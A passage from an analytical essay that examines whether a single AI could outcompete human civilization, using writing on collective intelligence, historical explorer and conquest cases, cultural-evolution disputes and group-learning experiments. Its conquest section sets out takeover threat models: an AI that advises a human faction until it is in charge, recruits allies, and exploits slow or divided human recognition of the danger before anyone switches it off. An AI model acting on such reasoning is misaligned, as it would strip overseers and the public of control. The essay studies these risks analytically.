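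This conclusion holds only if people give control to whoever would reach the goal fastest, and they often do not. A minister can know less than her civil servants and still have the power to dismiss them, which she can use without learning everything they know. Krakauer grades the evidence for most parts of his theory but lists no evidence for this one. In 2016 he feared the "aggressive App" rather than an autonomous machine, but in the newer paper, dependence on an app can end with a machine in charge.

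### Large models as cultural and social technologies

Krakauer does not think AI is weak. In the interview he compares a neural network to a steam engine. The engine gave people access to energy built up in coal, and the network gives them access to knowledge built up in libraries, where they could previously borrow only one book at a time.

Farrell and colleagues hold a similar view, and explain why they classify large models with print, markets and bureaucracies. Print gives people access to what others have written. Markets and bureaucracies compress information that nobody could handle in full. A price summarizes countless facts about supply and demand, and a government category such as "unemployed" summarizes millions of different lives. Both leave out a great deal, but they let strangers coordinate. Large models combine these functions, giving people access to a vast body of writing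 and also summarizing and rearranging it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on thousands of earlier applicants, and on the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

On this account, the intelligence in a large model comes from the people who wrote, rated and used the text. But Farrell and colleagues say that cultural technologies would achieve nothing if individuals could not observe the world, change their beliefs and think of new goals. If nobody invented anything, there would be nothing worth copying. This qualifies step 1's claim that human power comes *mostly* from culture, institutions and artifacts. Because culture multiplies what individuals can do, it's hard to say how much of the result comes from culture and how much from individuals.

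Their comparison also shows how a technology can do great harm without having goals. Central banks, for example, judged the financial system by a few key figures and paid little attention to housing, where the instability behind the 2008 crisis was building up. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to shift power toward those who can deploy them and away from the people whose data the models use. They also note that societies learned to limit the damage from earlier technologies, with libel laws and editors for print and deposit insurance for banks. These protections worked to varying degrees, and people had to campaign for them.

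Farrell and colleagues wrote this in March 2025, mostly about models that answer questions, and their description fits less well now that AI agents can work on a task for days. They say that intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, and set new goals. An AI agent repairing a company's software does some of this. It runs the program, reads the errors, drops an explanation that does not fit and tries another. Unlike a library, it can notice that a plan has failed and make a new one. A person chose the overall goal, but the agent chooses many smaller ones along the way.

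They could reply that the model inside the agent still gets its abilities from human culture. That is true, but knowing where the abilities came from doesn't tell us what the agent can do with them. A doctor learned medicine from other people, but she can act without asking them. They could also point out that they denied only that making models larger would turn them into agents. They may be right about that, because developers built today's agents partly by giving models tools and training them on long tasks. But the claim gives little reassurance, since developers have already done those things.

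So their account supports the idea that an AI needs a society to become capable, but it does not show that the AI still needs that society's cooperation afterward, which step 3 requires.

### Many minds instead of one

James Evans, who helped write that paper, expects much more of AI in his 2026 article with Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas. They predict an intelligence explosion and say that, in a sense, it has already begun.

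Evans and colleagues argue from history that each earlier leap in intelligence produced a new kind of group instead of a better brain. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let people build on what others knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions pursue plans for longer than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy, so they call the system more intelligent than the scribe. They expect AI to continue the pattern, with eight billion people working alongside hundreds of billions of AI agents and eventually trillions. People and agents would form many temporary partnerships, in which one person might direct a hundred agents in the morning and share one agent with a hundred people in the afternoon. They also see a kind of group inside single models, citing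 an experiment in which models that had learned to reason debated with themselves.

The primate example does not fit their claim well. It comes from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who hypothesized that life in larger groups favored larger brains, so in that case the brain improved along with the group. The later examples fit better, but people then could not enlarge their own brains, and organizing themselves was the main way they could get more done. Engineers can both improve an AI model and run more copies of it. History is therefore a good reason to expect gains from groups of AIs, but not to expect that improving each AI will matter less.

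Evans and colleagues also propose governing these agents through roles and rules, as human societies do. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury are supposed to do, whoever holds those roles. AI agents and people would each have defined roles, with rules for how agents hand work to one another and how others check the results. Developers now make models behave well largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents.

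They apply the same idea to governments, which they think will need AI systems of their own. A labor department's AI could check whether a company's hiring software discriminates, and a court's AI could check whether the risk scores that another branch of government uses meet constitutional standards. These systems would have different values built in, such as fairness or transparency, so that they could check one another. Without such systems, Evans and colleagues say, financial regulators would have to rely on graduates with spreadsheets to catch colluding AI trading systems.

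The best reason for this proposal is that agents that behave well separately can still produce bad results together, as drivers who each choose the quickest route can cause a traffic jam. Correcting each agent individually would not solve that problem, but better rules might. The proposal's weakness is its comparison with courts. A judge who takes bribes can lose her job and go to prison, which is part of why the role works. Evans and colleagues don't say what would replace these penalties for an agent that can copy itself. The checks would also be weaker if the auditing AI and the AI it audits came from the same model, because both might make the same mistakes. Whether institutions can hold AI in check would then depend on how much of the checking people still did.

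Their warning against policies meant to prevent a single giant mind is less convincing. They do not name any such policy, and many of the obvious ones would also help against a large population of agents. A rule that companies must test a model before release covers every copy of it, and a limit on computing power restricts the number of copies as well as the size of each. Tests of one agent at a time could miss what thousands of them do together, which is a good reason to add tests of groups but not to drop tests of single agents.

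Evans and Agüera y Arcas hold posts at both the Santa Fe Institute and Google, and Bratton also lists a Google affiliation. Google would probably benefit if governments worried less about very powerful AI systems. This does not make their argument wrong, but it is a reason to want support for it from people without a stake in the answer.

Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* describes a September 2026 meeting that the three organized with Google's Alice Guan, with some funding from Google. The participants discussed symbiogenesis, the process in which separate organisms combine into a new form of life, and asked whether people and AI might merge in a similar way. Santa Fe Institute's news brief *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reported a similar suggestion by Michael Hochberg and Paul Rainey, who considered whether natural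 selection might come to act on people and AI as one unit. Such a merger might not go well for people. The bacteria that became the energy-producing parts of our cells can no longer live outside them, an extreme form of the dependence that Krakauer fears.

These writers all think that intelligence is largely social, but they disagree about how powerful AI will be. Farrell and colleagues think present-day models are not the kind of thing that could seek power. Evans and colleagues expect AI to become enormously powerful, with the power spread over many minds. Both views imply that a lone AI will not outcompete civilization, but the second implies this only because Evans and colleagues predict that AI's power will be spread out.

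### Societies as superintelligences, and their stupidity

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, takes the social view of intelligence further than any of them. In a 2025 talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, all of which can do things that no person could do alone. He gave the example of kaizen, a Japanese system of factory management in which workers who received well-chosen information about the whole production process found ways to improve their own part of it, although none of them knew everything about making a car.

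Weyl concludes that AI should extend human relationships instead of working apart from them. He says an AI cut off from people would be dangerous because it would not receive the feedback that keeps a system stable. It would also be less useful because it would have no place in production, which gives companies that want to sell their AI a reason not to build it that way.

Weyl's comparison shows that people have long lived with things more capable than any individual, but it does not show that they could live safely with such AI systems. Corporations and democracies consist of people, who can resign, strike or vote, and who need food and sleep. This limits what an institution can do against the wishes of all its members. An institution made mostly of AI agents would not have the same limits. Even with these limits, states and churches have often treated people terribly, so an institution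 can be superintelligent in Weyl's sense without being safe. Closer contact between AI and people would not remove the danger either, because it would also give AI systems a place inside human institutions.

Petter Holme, who studies networks, responds to Evans and colleagues in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a post he calls friendly chatter. He admires Evans' work but thinks they tell only half the story, because groups can make their members stupider as well as cleverer. He points to public debate about AI and to the falling returns on scientific research, which he takes to show that collective intelligence does not keep growing with group size. He suggests that the two effects might now roughly cancel out. In that case, earlier gains in collective intelligence would have produced the knowledge that people feed into AI, but neither people nor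 groups of AI agents could get much beyond it.

Holme says this is possible but that nobody yet knows whether it is true. Falling returns in science are weak evidence for it, because scientists may have solved the easier problems first. But the mechanism is real, and one example is Krakauer's model of a society that gets stuck depending on its tools. Each person in the model makes a sensible choice, but together they end up in a situation most of them would rather avoid.

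Collective stupidity would make a large group of AI agents less capable than Evans and colleagues expect. But it would also make civilization a weaker opponent, since governments that disagreed about a threat might respond late or not at all. The four steps depend on what people can do together against an AI, and the total knowledge in their libraries and laboratories may be a poor guide to that.

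Holme recommends that researchers stop relying on analogies between AI and human society, though he admits he has just used one himself. He says AI agents imitate people now, but commercial pressure could soon make them very different. This criticism could also be made of Evans and colleagues' analogy between Sumerian scribes and AI agents, and of step 2 of the collective-intelligence argument, which assumes that an AI's power would depend on the same things as human power.

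## Evidence from history and anthropology

The first step of the collective-intelligence argument is that human power comes mostly from culture, institutions and artifacts. European explorers stranded in strange countries have often tested this by accident, because their cases show whether clever people can work out how to live in an unfamiliar place. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) call these cases "the lost European explorer experiment" in *The cultural niche*, and Levy drew on them for his argument against the Martian model.

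### Explorers who died where other people lived well

In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveler, set out with two ships to find the Northwest Passage, the sea route around the north of North America. He had a carefully chosen crew, a large library and three years' supply of food. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and when food ran short the men left them and tried to walk to safety. According to Boyd's *Culture*, all 129 died. Yet Inuit people had lived in the region for at least 700 years, and their name for the island's main harbor means "lots of fat".

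The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters, starting in 1903, on King William Island, where Franklin's expedition had been stranded. He sought out the Netsilik Inuit, who taught him how to dress in skins, catch seals and drive a dog team. These skills got his party through both winters, and they became the first to complete the Northwest Passage. Boyd and his co-authors conclude that Franklin's men had the same natural intelligence as the Inuit, but failed to learn how to feed themselves in two years.

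Their description of Inuit equipment helps explain the failure. A hunter needs a powerful bow to kill caribou from a distance, and the simplest powerful bow is a long one made of springy wood. The Central Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler, so they made short bows, which break easily if they are thick. They therefore made the bow thin and wide, curved its ends away from the archer, and strengthened the back with a web of sinew. They lashed the sinew on because none of their glues would hold in the cold and damp. A stranded sailor would have had to work all this out while hungry, and he would also have needed a harpoon, a lamp and waterproof boots.

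The causes of the deaths are uncertain. Boyd and his co-authors name starvation and scurvy, and add that lead from the tinned food may have made things worse. If it did, the men's ignorance explains less of what happened to them. The comparison with the Netsilik is also uneven. The Inuit of the region lived in small groups, and a coast that could feed them might not have fed 129 more people, however skilled. Amundsen had far fewer men to feed. The sailors also had little reason to practice seal hunting while their own stores lasted, so they may have spent much less than two years learning.

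The Australian case has similar complications, because the expedition's trouble started with a bad estimate of the journey time. In 1860 Robert Burke set out to cross the continent from south to north. Henrich and McElreath, in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, describe a party of four men who left their base camp with five loaded camels, a horse and food for twelve weeks. They took eight weeks to reach the northern coast, so they were bound to run short of food on the way back. They began eating their pack animals, and after twelve weeks one of the men, Gray, died of illness and exhaustion.

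Local knowledge might still have saved the others. Levy writes that Aboriginal people gave the explorers cakes made from nardoo seeds. The explorers thought these people inferior and turned down further help, but they copied what they had seen them do, grinding the seeds and mixing the powder with water. They had missed an earlier step, roasting the seed cases. The unroasted nardoo filled their stomachs but deprived them of vitamin B, and probably hastened their deaths. Their pride was as much to blame as the limits of their reasoning, but the missed step is good evidence that people can watch a technique, copy it carefully and still leave out an essential part.

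The explorers in both stories had a culture, so neither story tests intelligence without one. They brought camels, tinned food and books, the products of a large and inventive society, but those products suited a different place. Each case therefore compares two stocks of knowledge, and shows how little a clever person can do in a year or two to make up for having the wrong one. An AI trained on human writing would be better placed than Franklin if it tried to defeat a modern state, since much of that writing is about modern states. It would be closer to Burke's position if it tried to run a factory from written descriptions that left out what the workers do without thinking.

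The cases may also not be representative. Boyd and his co-authors say that the experiment has happened many times, but they give examples instead of a count, and a party that worked out how to live in a strange place would make a less memorable story. They also have a second kind of evidence, which does not depend on strangers.

### Skills that groups have lost

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland seem to have suffered an epidemic in the 1820s that killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members. The survivors followed custom and buried the dead with their possessions. Two explorers who wintered with them, in 1853 and 1861, reported that they had no kayaks, no bows and no leisters (three-pronged fishing spears), and that their snow houses lacked the long entrance tunnels that kept other Inuit warm. They couldn't hunt caribou, and they caught few of the fish in their streams.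 Around 1862 a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their shrinking population began to grow.

This case is better evidence for step 1 than the explorers' failure. The Polar Inuit knew their country, had every reason to want the tools and remembered that such things had existed, but for about forty years they could not make them again. Pride or tinned food might explain the explorers' failure, but not this one. The case also suggests that improving a tool is easier than reinventing it. The newcomers brought broad kayaks, which the Polar Inuit reshaped over the next half century until they resembled the slim kayaks of West Greenland.

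Tasmania is the more famous case but also the more doubtful one. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and cultural evolution*, argued that the Tasmanians then lost skills because too few people remained in contact with one another. In his mathematical model, learners try to copy the most skilled person they know, and most of them do a little worse. A large population will probably still produce somebody who equals or surpasses the old master, whom the next generation can copy, but a small one may not, so the skill declines.

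Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, deny that Tasmanian culture became less complex. They say the only artifact Tasmanians are known to have given up is the bone point, which they stopped making about 4,000 years ago. Making one only required breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making things that were harder to learn, including woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, and they kept up a rich tradition of song and dance. Henrich defined a complex skill as one that is hard to copy, and by that definition losing bone points was not a loss of complexity.

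Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later that year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, but they left Tasmania for a separate paper and remarked that little in the theory hinges on a single example. The theory could indeed be true even if it were false of Tasmania, but Henrich had built the model to explain Tasmania, and writers have often repeated the case as fact. Archaeologists might have missed losses of wooden or skin objects, which rot, but that would only make the case uncertain. A defender of step 1 would do better to cite the Polar Inuit.

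The two sides also disagree about whom people learn from. Vaesen and colleagues cite studies of small-scale societies in which children learn mainly from their parents. If people learn only from their parents, living in a large population with a brilliant hunter doesn't help them. Henrich and colleagues read the same studies as describing two stages, in which people first learn from their parents and then change what they do if they see someone doing better. Aka foragers, for example, learn from great hunters and respected shamans. The two-stage account seems more plausible for skills whose results everyone can see, such as hunting.

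The critics have a stronger point about how a shrinking group would respond. They imagine a village that catches 100 fish a day with nets, loses some of its members to disease and can then catch only 90. Henrich's account requires the village to switch to hand lines. But with fewer people to feed, it might keep using nets, or its members could practice more, eat other foods or trade with their neighbors. So a smaller population can keep a difficult skill for a long time, and only a sudden loss of the people who have it, as in Greenland, is sure to be dangerous.

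### Toolkits across the Pacific

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the tools that ten Pacific island societies used for fishing and gathering seafood around the time of early European contact. Two earlier studies had found no link between population size and tools, but they dealt with peoples on continents, where groups can learn from their neighbors, and nobody had measured how often they did.

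Kline and Boyd counted each society's tools and the parts in each tool, and found that societies with small populations generally had fewer and simpler tools. According to the science writer Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counts as one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counts as sixteen. The toolkits ranged from 13 kinds of tool in Malekula to 71 in Hawaii, which had about 275,000 people.

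With only ten societies in the sample, one or two unusual islands could have a large effect on the result. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* concludes that the figures from Tasmania and Oceania do not support Henrich's model. Vaesen and colleagues accept that Kline and Boyd found a correlation but question its cause. Larger societies also tend to have specialists, such as full-time carpenters, who can master harder techniques because they do not have to master everything else. Kline and Boyd did not control for this.

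Vaesen and colleagues then counted the studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation. They found eight, and only two supported the population theory: the Pacific comparison and a study of small-scale food producers in several parts of the world. In four others, tool complexity correlated only with environmental risk, the danger that a food supply will fail. People who depend on a few migrating animals, for example, need reliable harpoons. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) goes further and claims that all the data on hunter-gatherers support the risk explanation, and that Henrich's model works only if we assume implausibly high levels of skill.

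The results for farmers and herders fit the theory better. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* covers 40 small-scale societies. Differences in population accounted for about 27 percent of the variation in how many kinds of food-getting tool they had, and 39 percent of the variation in the tools' total number of parts. Risk explained no further variation once the researchers controlled for population.

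Henrich and colleagues offer an explanation for why some studies find no link between population size and cultural complexity. In their theory, complexity depends on how many people share information, and a census of one band of foragers does not measure this if the band is in regular touch with its neighbors. A group of 300 people might be learning from 10,000. This is a fair answer to the negative studies, but it also weakens the positive results that rely on a census, except on islands, where population and contact are easier to tell apart. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* describes the hypothesis as prominent but highly debated, and mentions the suggestion that it predicts better for food producers than for hunter-gatherers.

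This dispute matters less to step 1 of the collective-intelligence argument than its intensity suggests. Vaesen and colleagues disagree with Henrich about why some groups have inherited more elaborate tools than others, but they do not claim that individuals invent their own harpoons. One of their alternative explanations, specialization, is itself a way in which groups outdo individuals. The dispute matters more for predictions about AI. If knowledge grew reliably with the number of minds, running a million copies of a model should produce a great deal of knowledge. The archaeological record is too uneven to support that prediction confidently.

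Evidence from industrial societies is more relevant to whether an AI could outcompete a modern civilization. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) point out that more than one person independently arrived at calculus, at the telephone and at natural selection. They infer that the necessary ideas were already in circulation and that no single genius was indispensable. They also describe a study of American patents from 1880 to 1940, in which counties with more people produced more patents per person, and more still if their inhabitants had more varied backgrounds. The researchers measured variety by surnames, and found that people with the same surname patented more when they lived in a more varied county. Inventive people may have moved to such places, so the researchers also used changes in immigration caused by events such as famines abroad and new railway routes to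 test whether variety itself increased patenting.

This is good evidence that inventors depend on the people around them, but weaker evidence that ability matters little. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so Europe would have had it without either one, but that doesn't show that two average people would have invented it. The patent study compares people in different places, not people of different ability.

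### Small forces that conquered empires

Franklin's men died in a place they did not understand, but in the early sixteenth century Spanish and Portuguese soldiers took over places that they did not understand either. Macmillan's textbook *Spanish Conquest in the New World* says that Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon. He took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, two years later. Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca empire with 168 men and 67 horses, according to Macmillan. He captured the emperor Atahualpa, who had some forty thousand soldiers nearby, collected a ransom in gold and then executed him.

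In *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo uses these conquests as a warning against the view, which he attributes to Paul Christiano among others, that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. His third example, Afonso de Albuquerque, planned to gain control of Indian Ocean trade for Portugal by seizing the ocean's strategic ports. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had largely carried out his plan. The conquerors had a tiny share of the world's resources. Their technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly, and they spent much of their time fighting other Spaniards and Portuguese. Cortés also knew almost nothing about Mexico when he arrived.

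Kokotajlo thinks that technology alone can't explain this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they knew the country much better. He attributes the difference to skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Europeans had gained from experience. The Portuguese had spent over a century sailing around Africa and seizing ports, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done. Kokotajlo admits that he is not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI, but he concludes that an AI might need only a moderate advantage of the same kind.

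Kokotajlo's critics mainly object that disease helped the Spanish win. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlán and killed thousands of people in 1521, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* says the epidemic contributed as much to the city's fall as Spanish arms and strategy. Kokotajlo replied that disease can't have reduced the empires' strength by more than about 90 percent. On that estimate, a small force that beat a society 10,000 times its size still beat the equivalent of one about 1,000 times its size. A critic answered that strength does not fall in proportion to numbers, because a society that has lost nine-tenths of its people has also lost its chain of command. The critic is probably right, though it is hard to say how much of the loss came before the decisive battles. Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to times of chaos, but withdrew that caveat after reading three histories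 of the conquests.

He also correctly points out that disease did not help Albuquerque. But Albuquerque took trading ports and left the great states of India and Persia standing. The ports were very valuable, but controlling them was much less than controlling a civilization, so the one case without disease also had the most modest result.

Local allies are a more serious problem for using these conquests as evidence against step 3, the claim that one AI could neither seize nor rebuild what civilization has. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists divisions within the empires among the reasons historians give for their defeat, and describes how Pizarro gained allies from the Incas' internal conflicts on his way to Cuzco. Cortés also had native groups on his side, so neither conquest was the work of a few hundred men alone. Kokotajlo accepts this and says the conquests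 succeeded largely through diplomacy. He treats them as precedents for the scenario in the first section, in which an AI advises one human faction and ends up in charge.

An AI that recruited human allies, as Cortés did, would not be acting alone, so the conquests do not refute the collective-intelligence argument. But they do show that the argument offers little reassurance. Many of the people who helped Cortés were pursuing sensible aims of their own against an empire they had good reason to hate, and none of them had to want Spanish rule to help bring it about.

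The conquerors also had a civilization behind them, in which a great many people had developed their horses, steel, gunpowder, ships and experience of conquest over many centuries. In this respect the conquests support step 1. If Kokotajlo is right that 500 local warriors could not have done the same with borrowed equipment, that is another example of people lacking a skill because they did not grow up among those who have it. But the conquests also show that a small party can carry enough of a civilization with it to be dangerous far from home. According to Kokotajlo, Cortés and Pizarro more or less finished their conquests without support from Spain.

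### Would an AI resemble the conquerors?

An AI trained on human writing would also start with much of a civilization's knowledge, having read histories, law codes and military manuals. In some ways it would be better off than Cortés, who had to learn about Mexican politics as he went along.

The Spanish had an advantage because Europe and the Americas had built up different knowledge in isolation from each other, so the Aztecs had never met cavalry and had no time to work out how to stop it. An AI that learned from human writing, by contrast, would share most of its knowledge with the people it wanted to defeat. Its advantage would have to come from using that knowledge faster or better, or from its own secret discoveries. Kokotajlo concedes that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but suggests that greater intelligence could perhaps substitute for experience. His historical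 cases can't support that suggestion, because by his own account the conquerors were not more intelligent than the people they conquered.

The Aztecs could not reach Spain, where the conquerors' ships and weapons came from, whereas an AI would depend on data centers and power stations in the territory of the people it was fighting. Those people could switch them off, but only if they recognized the danger and agreed about it, which could be difficult. Atahualpa could have destroyed Pizarro's force before their meeting, but did not because he felt he had little to fear from 168 men.

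Societies that have time to learn do better against stronger outsiders. In the 1850s, Japan faced Western powers with far better weapons, and it kept its independence by modernizing its economy and army. People have had years to think about hostile AI, which is more warning than the Aztecs or the Incas had. But an AI that works openly and usefully for a decade might give people reasons to forget the warning.

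### Henrich's account in the debate over takeoff

Henrich's account of human success is also part of the debate over takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who expect a fast takeoff often point to human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew somewhat larger than those of other apes, and after a long period of little apparent change, their descendants took over the planet very quickly by evolutionary standards. They argue that an AI might make a similar leap after a similarly modest improvement.

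Henrich instead attributes the leap to a feedback loop created by the ability to accumulate culture. As groups came to know more, children who were good at learning from others had an advantage, and their larger brains could hold still more knowledge. Henrich and Muthukrishna say that human ancestors gained 56 billion neurons over about two million years, and that natural selection favored these neurons mainly for learning from others and passing knowledge on, and much less for solving problems alone.

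One contributor to the debate concludes that a species that accumulates no culture can go millions of years without changing much, while one that starts to accumulate it soon leaves the others behind. That change happens only once. Because people already accumulate culture, an AI that was slightly better at it would not get a second leap of the same kind. It would join the human economy as an unusually good worker and speed up progress, but it would not found a separate civilization that could do without everyone else. The contributor grants that people are individually cleverer than chimpanzees, and that ants could not reach the Moon whatever culture they had.

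Another participant replied that some technologies do not need a new culture. On this view, the main obstacle to building tiny self-replicating machines is research, which a sufficiently intelligent reasoner could do from known physics with existing equipment, as if solving a logic puzzle. Like Yudkowsky's argument about proteins, this assumes that the problem can be solved that way, which is the point in dispute. Most technology has not been developed like that. *The cultural evolution of technology*, by Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, describes how European shipbuilders took more than five hundred years to develop the modern ship's rudder, through many small changes, some of which made ships harder to steer. Blacksmiths in North America took about a century just to give the axe a heavier, flatter back. These people were not trying to solve a design problem as fast as possible, and a determined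 engineer with modern physics would have been much quicker, but even modern engineers have to build prototypes.

The weak point in Henrich's argument is the word "slightly", because an AI might accumulate knowledge in a different way, not just a little better. Boyd and his co-authors report that measured rates of cultural change in tools and buildings are about fifty times faster than rates of genetic change in bones and teeth. People gained that speed by passing on what they had learned instead of waiting for genes to change. As Yudkowsky pointed out, machines could change the method again by copying what they know. If the first change in method produced a leap, defenders of a slower takeoff need to explain why the second would not, and Henrich's account does not explain this.

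The same problem arises with all the cases of loss and failure in this section, because people depend on culture partly for reasons specific to humans. The Polar Inuit lost the kayak when the old people who held the knowledge died, but a machine can store a backup. In Henrich's model of Tasmania, skills are lost because a pupil is usually a little worse than the teacher, whereas a copied program is exactly as good as the original. Franklin's men had two years before they starved. An AI doesn't need food, but it does need electricity, and it would need materials, equipment and time to find out whether its designs worked. These cases cannot show how much those needs would hold it back.

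## Laboratory experiments on human groups

Historical cases rarely let us separate causes. Franklin's men lacked local knowledge, but they were also hungry and perhaps poisoned. In a laboratory, researchers can give everyone the same task and change one thing at a time, such as how many people a learner can watch. This control limits them to small tasks that usually take minutes or hours.

### Children and apes

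If people succeed because they are generally smarter than other apes, even small children should beat apes at every kind of mental task. If they succeed because they are good at learning from one another, children too young for school should be ahead mainly at social tasks. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these predictions by giving the same 16 tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tests were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward as it changed places. Six were about dealing with others, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution.

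On the physical tests, children and chimpanzees were both right about 68 percent of the time, and orangutans 59 percent. On the social tests, the children scored 74 percent, the chimpanzees 36 and the orangutans 33. Chimpanzees did better than children at adding quantities and at using a stick to pull in a reward that was out of reach, which 74 percent of the chimpanzees and 23 percent of the children did. All three species were equally good at pointing to a cup to ask for what was in it.

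Herrmann and colleagues conclude that people have evolved special skills for communicating with others and learning from them, and that children use these skills to acquire the rest of their culture's knowledge, including arithmetic. The case is good, but less clear-cut than the averages suggest. The widest gap was in copying a demonstrated solution, where the children scored 86 percent and the chimpanzees 10. That test makes up a third of the social score, and without it the children's lead over the chimpanzees on that score falls from 38 points to about 20. Guessing also raised scores on nearly all the physical tests but only a third of the social ones, and this may have hidden differences in physical reasoning.

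Herrmann and colleagues also point out that the children did better at some tests of cause and effect, such as working out from a rattle where a reward was. The special human ability might therefore be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. Age also complicates the comparison, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children were two and a half. Human adults are far better than any chimpanzee at reasoning about physical things. The researchers credit culture with most of the improvement after two and a half, but children's brains also keep developing after that age. The experiment shows that social skills develop first, but not that they produce the other skills.

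The rake experiment Levy cites, from Nagell, Olguin and Tomasello's *Processes of social learning in the tool use of chimpanzees* (1993), gives a better idea of what the children were doing. Some children and chimpanzees watched a person use the rake one way, and others watched a person use it another way. The children copied the method they had seen. The chimpanzees behaved the same way whichever method they had seen, although they did better than chimpanzees who had seen no demonstration. They had apparently learned what the rake could do and worked out how to handle it themselves. Call and Tomasello, in *The social learning of tool use by orangutans (Pongo pygmaeus)*, also found that it made no difference which method their 16 orangutans had watched.

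A species that copies only results must rediscover the method in every generation, so it could never develop a technique as intricate as making the Inuit bow. This is the best reason to think social learning, more than reasoning ability, sets humans apart. But some of the difference between humans and other apes seems to come from upbringing. Chimpanzees raised by people much like children can imitate new actions as well as children do, and have done better than children after a delay.

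### Passing a skill on

Other experiments test whether larger groups are better at keeping and improving a skill, which Henrich and his critics dispute when they interpret the historical record. *Bigger groups mean complex cultures* (Yong, 2013) describes an experiment in which Maxime Derex and his colleagues asked 366 male students to play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Players earned points by making an arrowhead or a fishing net. The net was worth more but harder to make. They watched a video of each task and then had fifteen attempts. After each attempt, they could see the others' scores and study one design step by step.

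By the end, the larger groups were more likely to be making both nets and arrowheads. Their nets were as good as the original and their arrowheads were better. In the smaller groups the nets became simpler and the arrowheads never improved. As in Henrich's model, most copies were a little worse than the original, and the larger groups were more likely to produce one that wasn't.

Andersson and Read (2014) reanalyzed the results in *Group size and cultural complexity* and claimed that larger groups had done worse. In *Derex et al. reply*, Derex (2014) estimated that a player alone would have an 80 percent chance of ending the game making only arrowheads. If group size made no difference to this chance, both members of a pair would end up making only arrowheads 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), but all sixteen members of a large group would do so only about 3 percent of the time. The numbers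 of groups that lost the net were close to these predictions. Individual players in larger groups were slightly more likely to make nets, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Derex is right that one good net-maker is enough for the theory, because everyone else can copy that person. But the advantage of large groups is modest. They kept the net because they had more people who might keep making it, and there is little sign that belonging to a large group made anyone more skillful.

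*The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, published in 2014 by Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues, reports a companion experiment with chains of learners. In some chains, learners could watch only one member of the previous generation, while in others they could watch five. The tasks were editing an image on a computer and tying complicated knots. Learners who could watch five people kept and built up much more skill. Henrich told Yong that for making complex tools it is "better to be social than smart". But neither experiment compared clever people with less clever ones, so the results cannot show whether being social or being smart matters more.

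An experiment with paper planes found the opposite. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) recruited 543 students, most of whom worked in chains of eight generations. Each student in a chain folded one plane after studying the planes of one, two or four people from the previous generation. The other students worked alone and folded eight planes each. By the eighth generation, flight distance had improved by 1.21 meters in the chains where students learned from one person. It improved by 1.38 meters among the students who worked alone. Distance did not reliably improve when students learned from two or four people, even though they had seen more varied planes and, at the start, better ones.

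Fay and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to how much learners could ignore. In the earlier experiments, learners could see everyone's scores and study only the best performer, and in one of Muthukrishna's experiments nearly all of them chose to study a single person. In the plane experiment, learners had to look at every plane, good or bad. Students with more planes to look at copied less accurately, and the researchers suggest this was because they had too much to remember. More complicated designs may also have been harder to copy, and the researchers could not separate these causes.

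This explanation is plausible, and it changes what the earlier experiments show. A larger group helped when somebody had already ranked its members. Outside the laboratory, institutions such as exams, prizes and markets rank people, often badly. A large population without such institutions might gain little from its size.

### A general ability for groups

Some groups may also be consistently better at solving problems than others. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on other kinds, and psychologists call the common factor general intelligence. In 2010 Anita Woolley and her colleagues reported a similar factor for groups. They gave 699 people, working in groups of two to five, tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming and dividing up limited resources. Groups that were good at one task tended to be good at the others, and in the first of their two studies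 a single factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation in performance. It also predicted how well a group would later play checkers against a computer.

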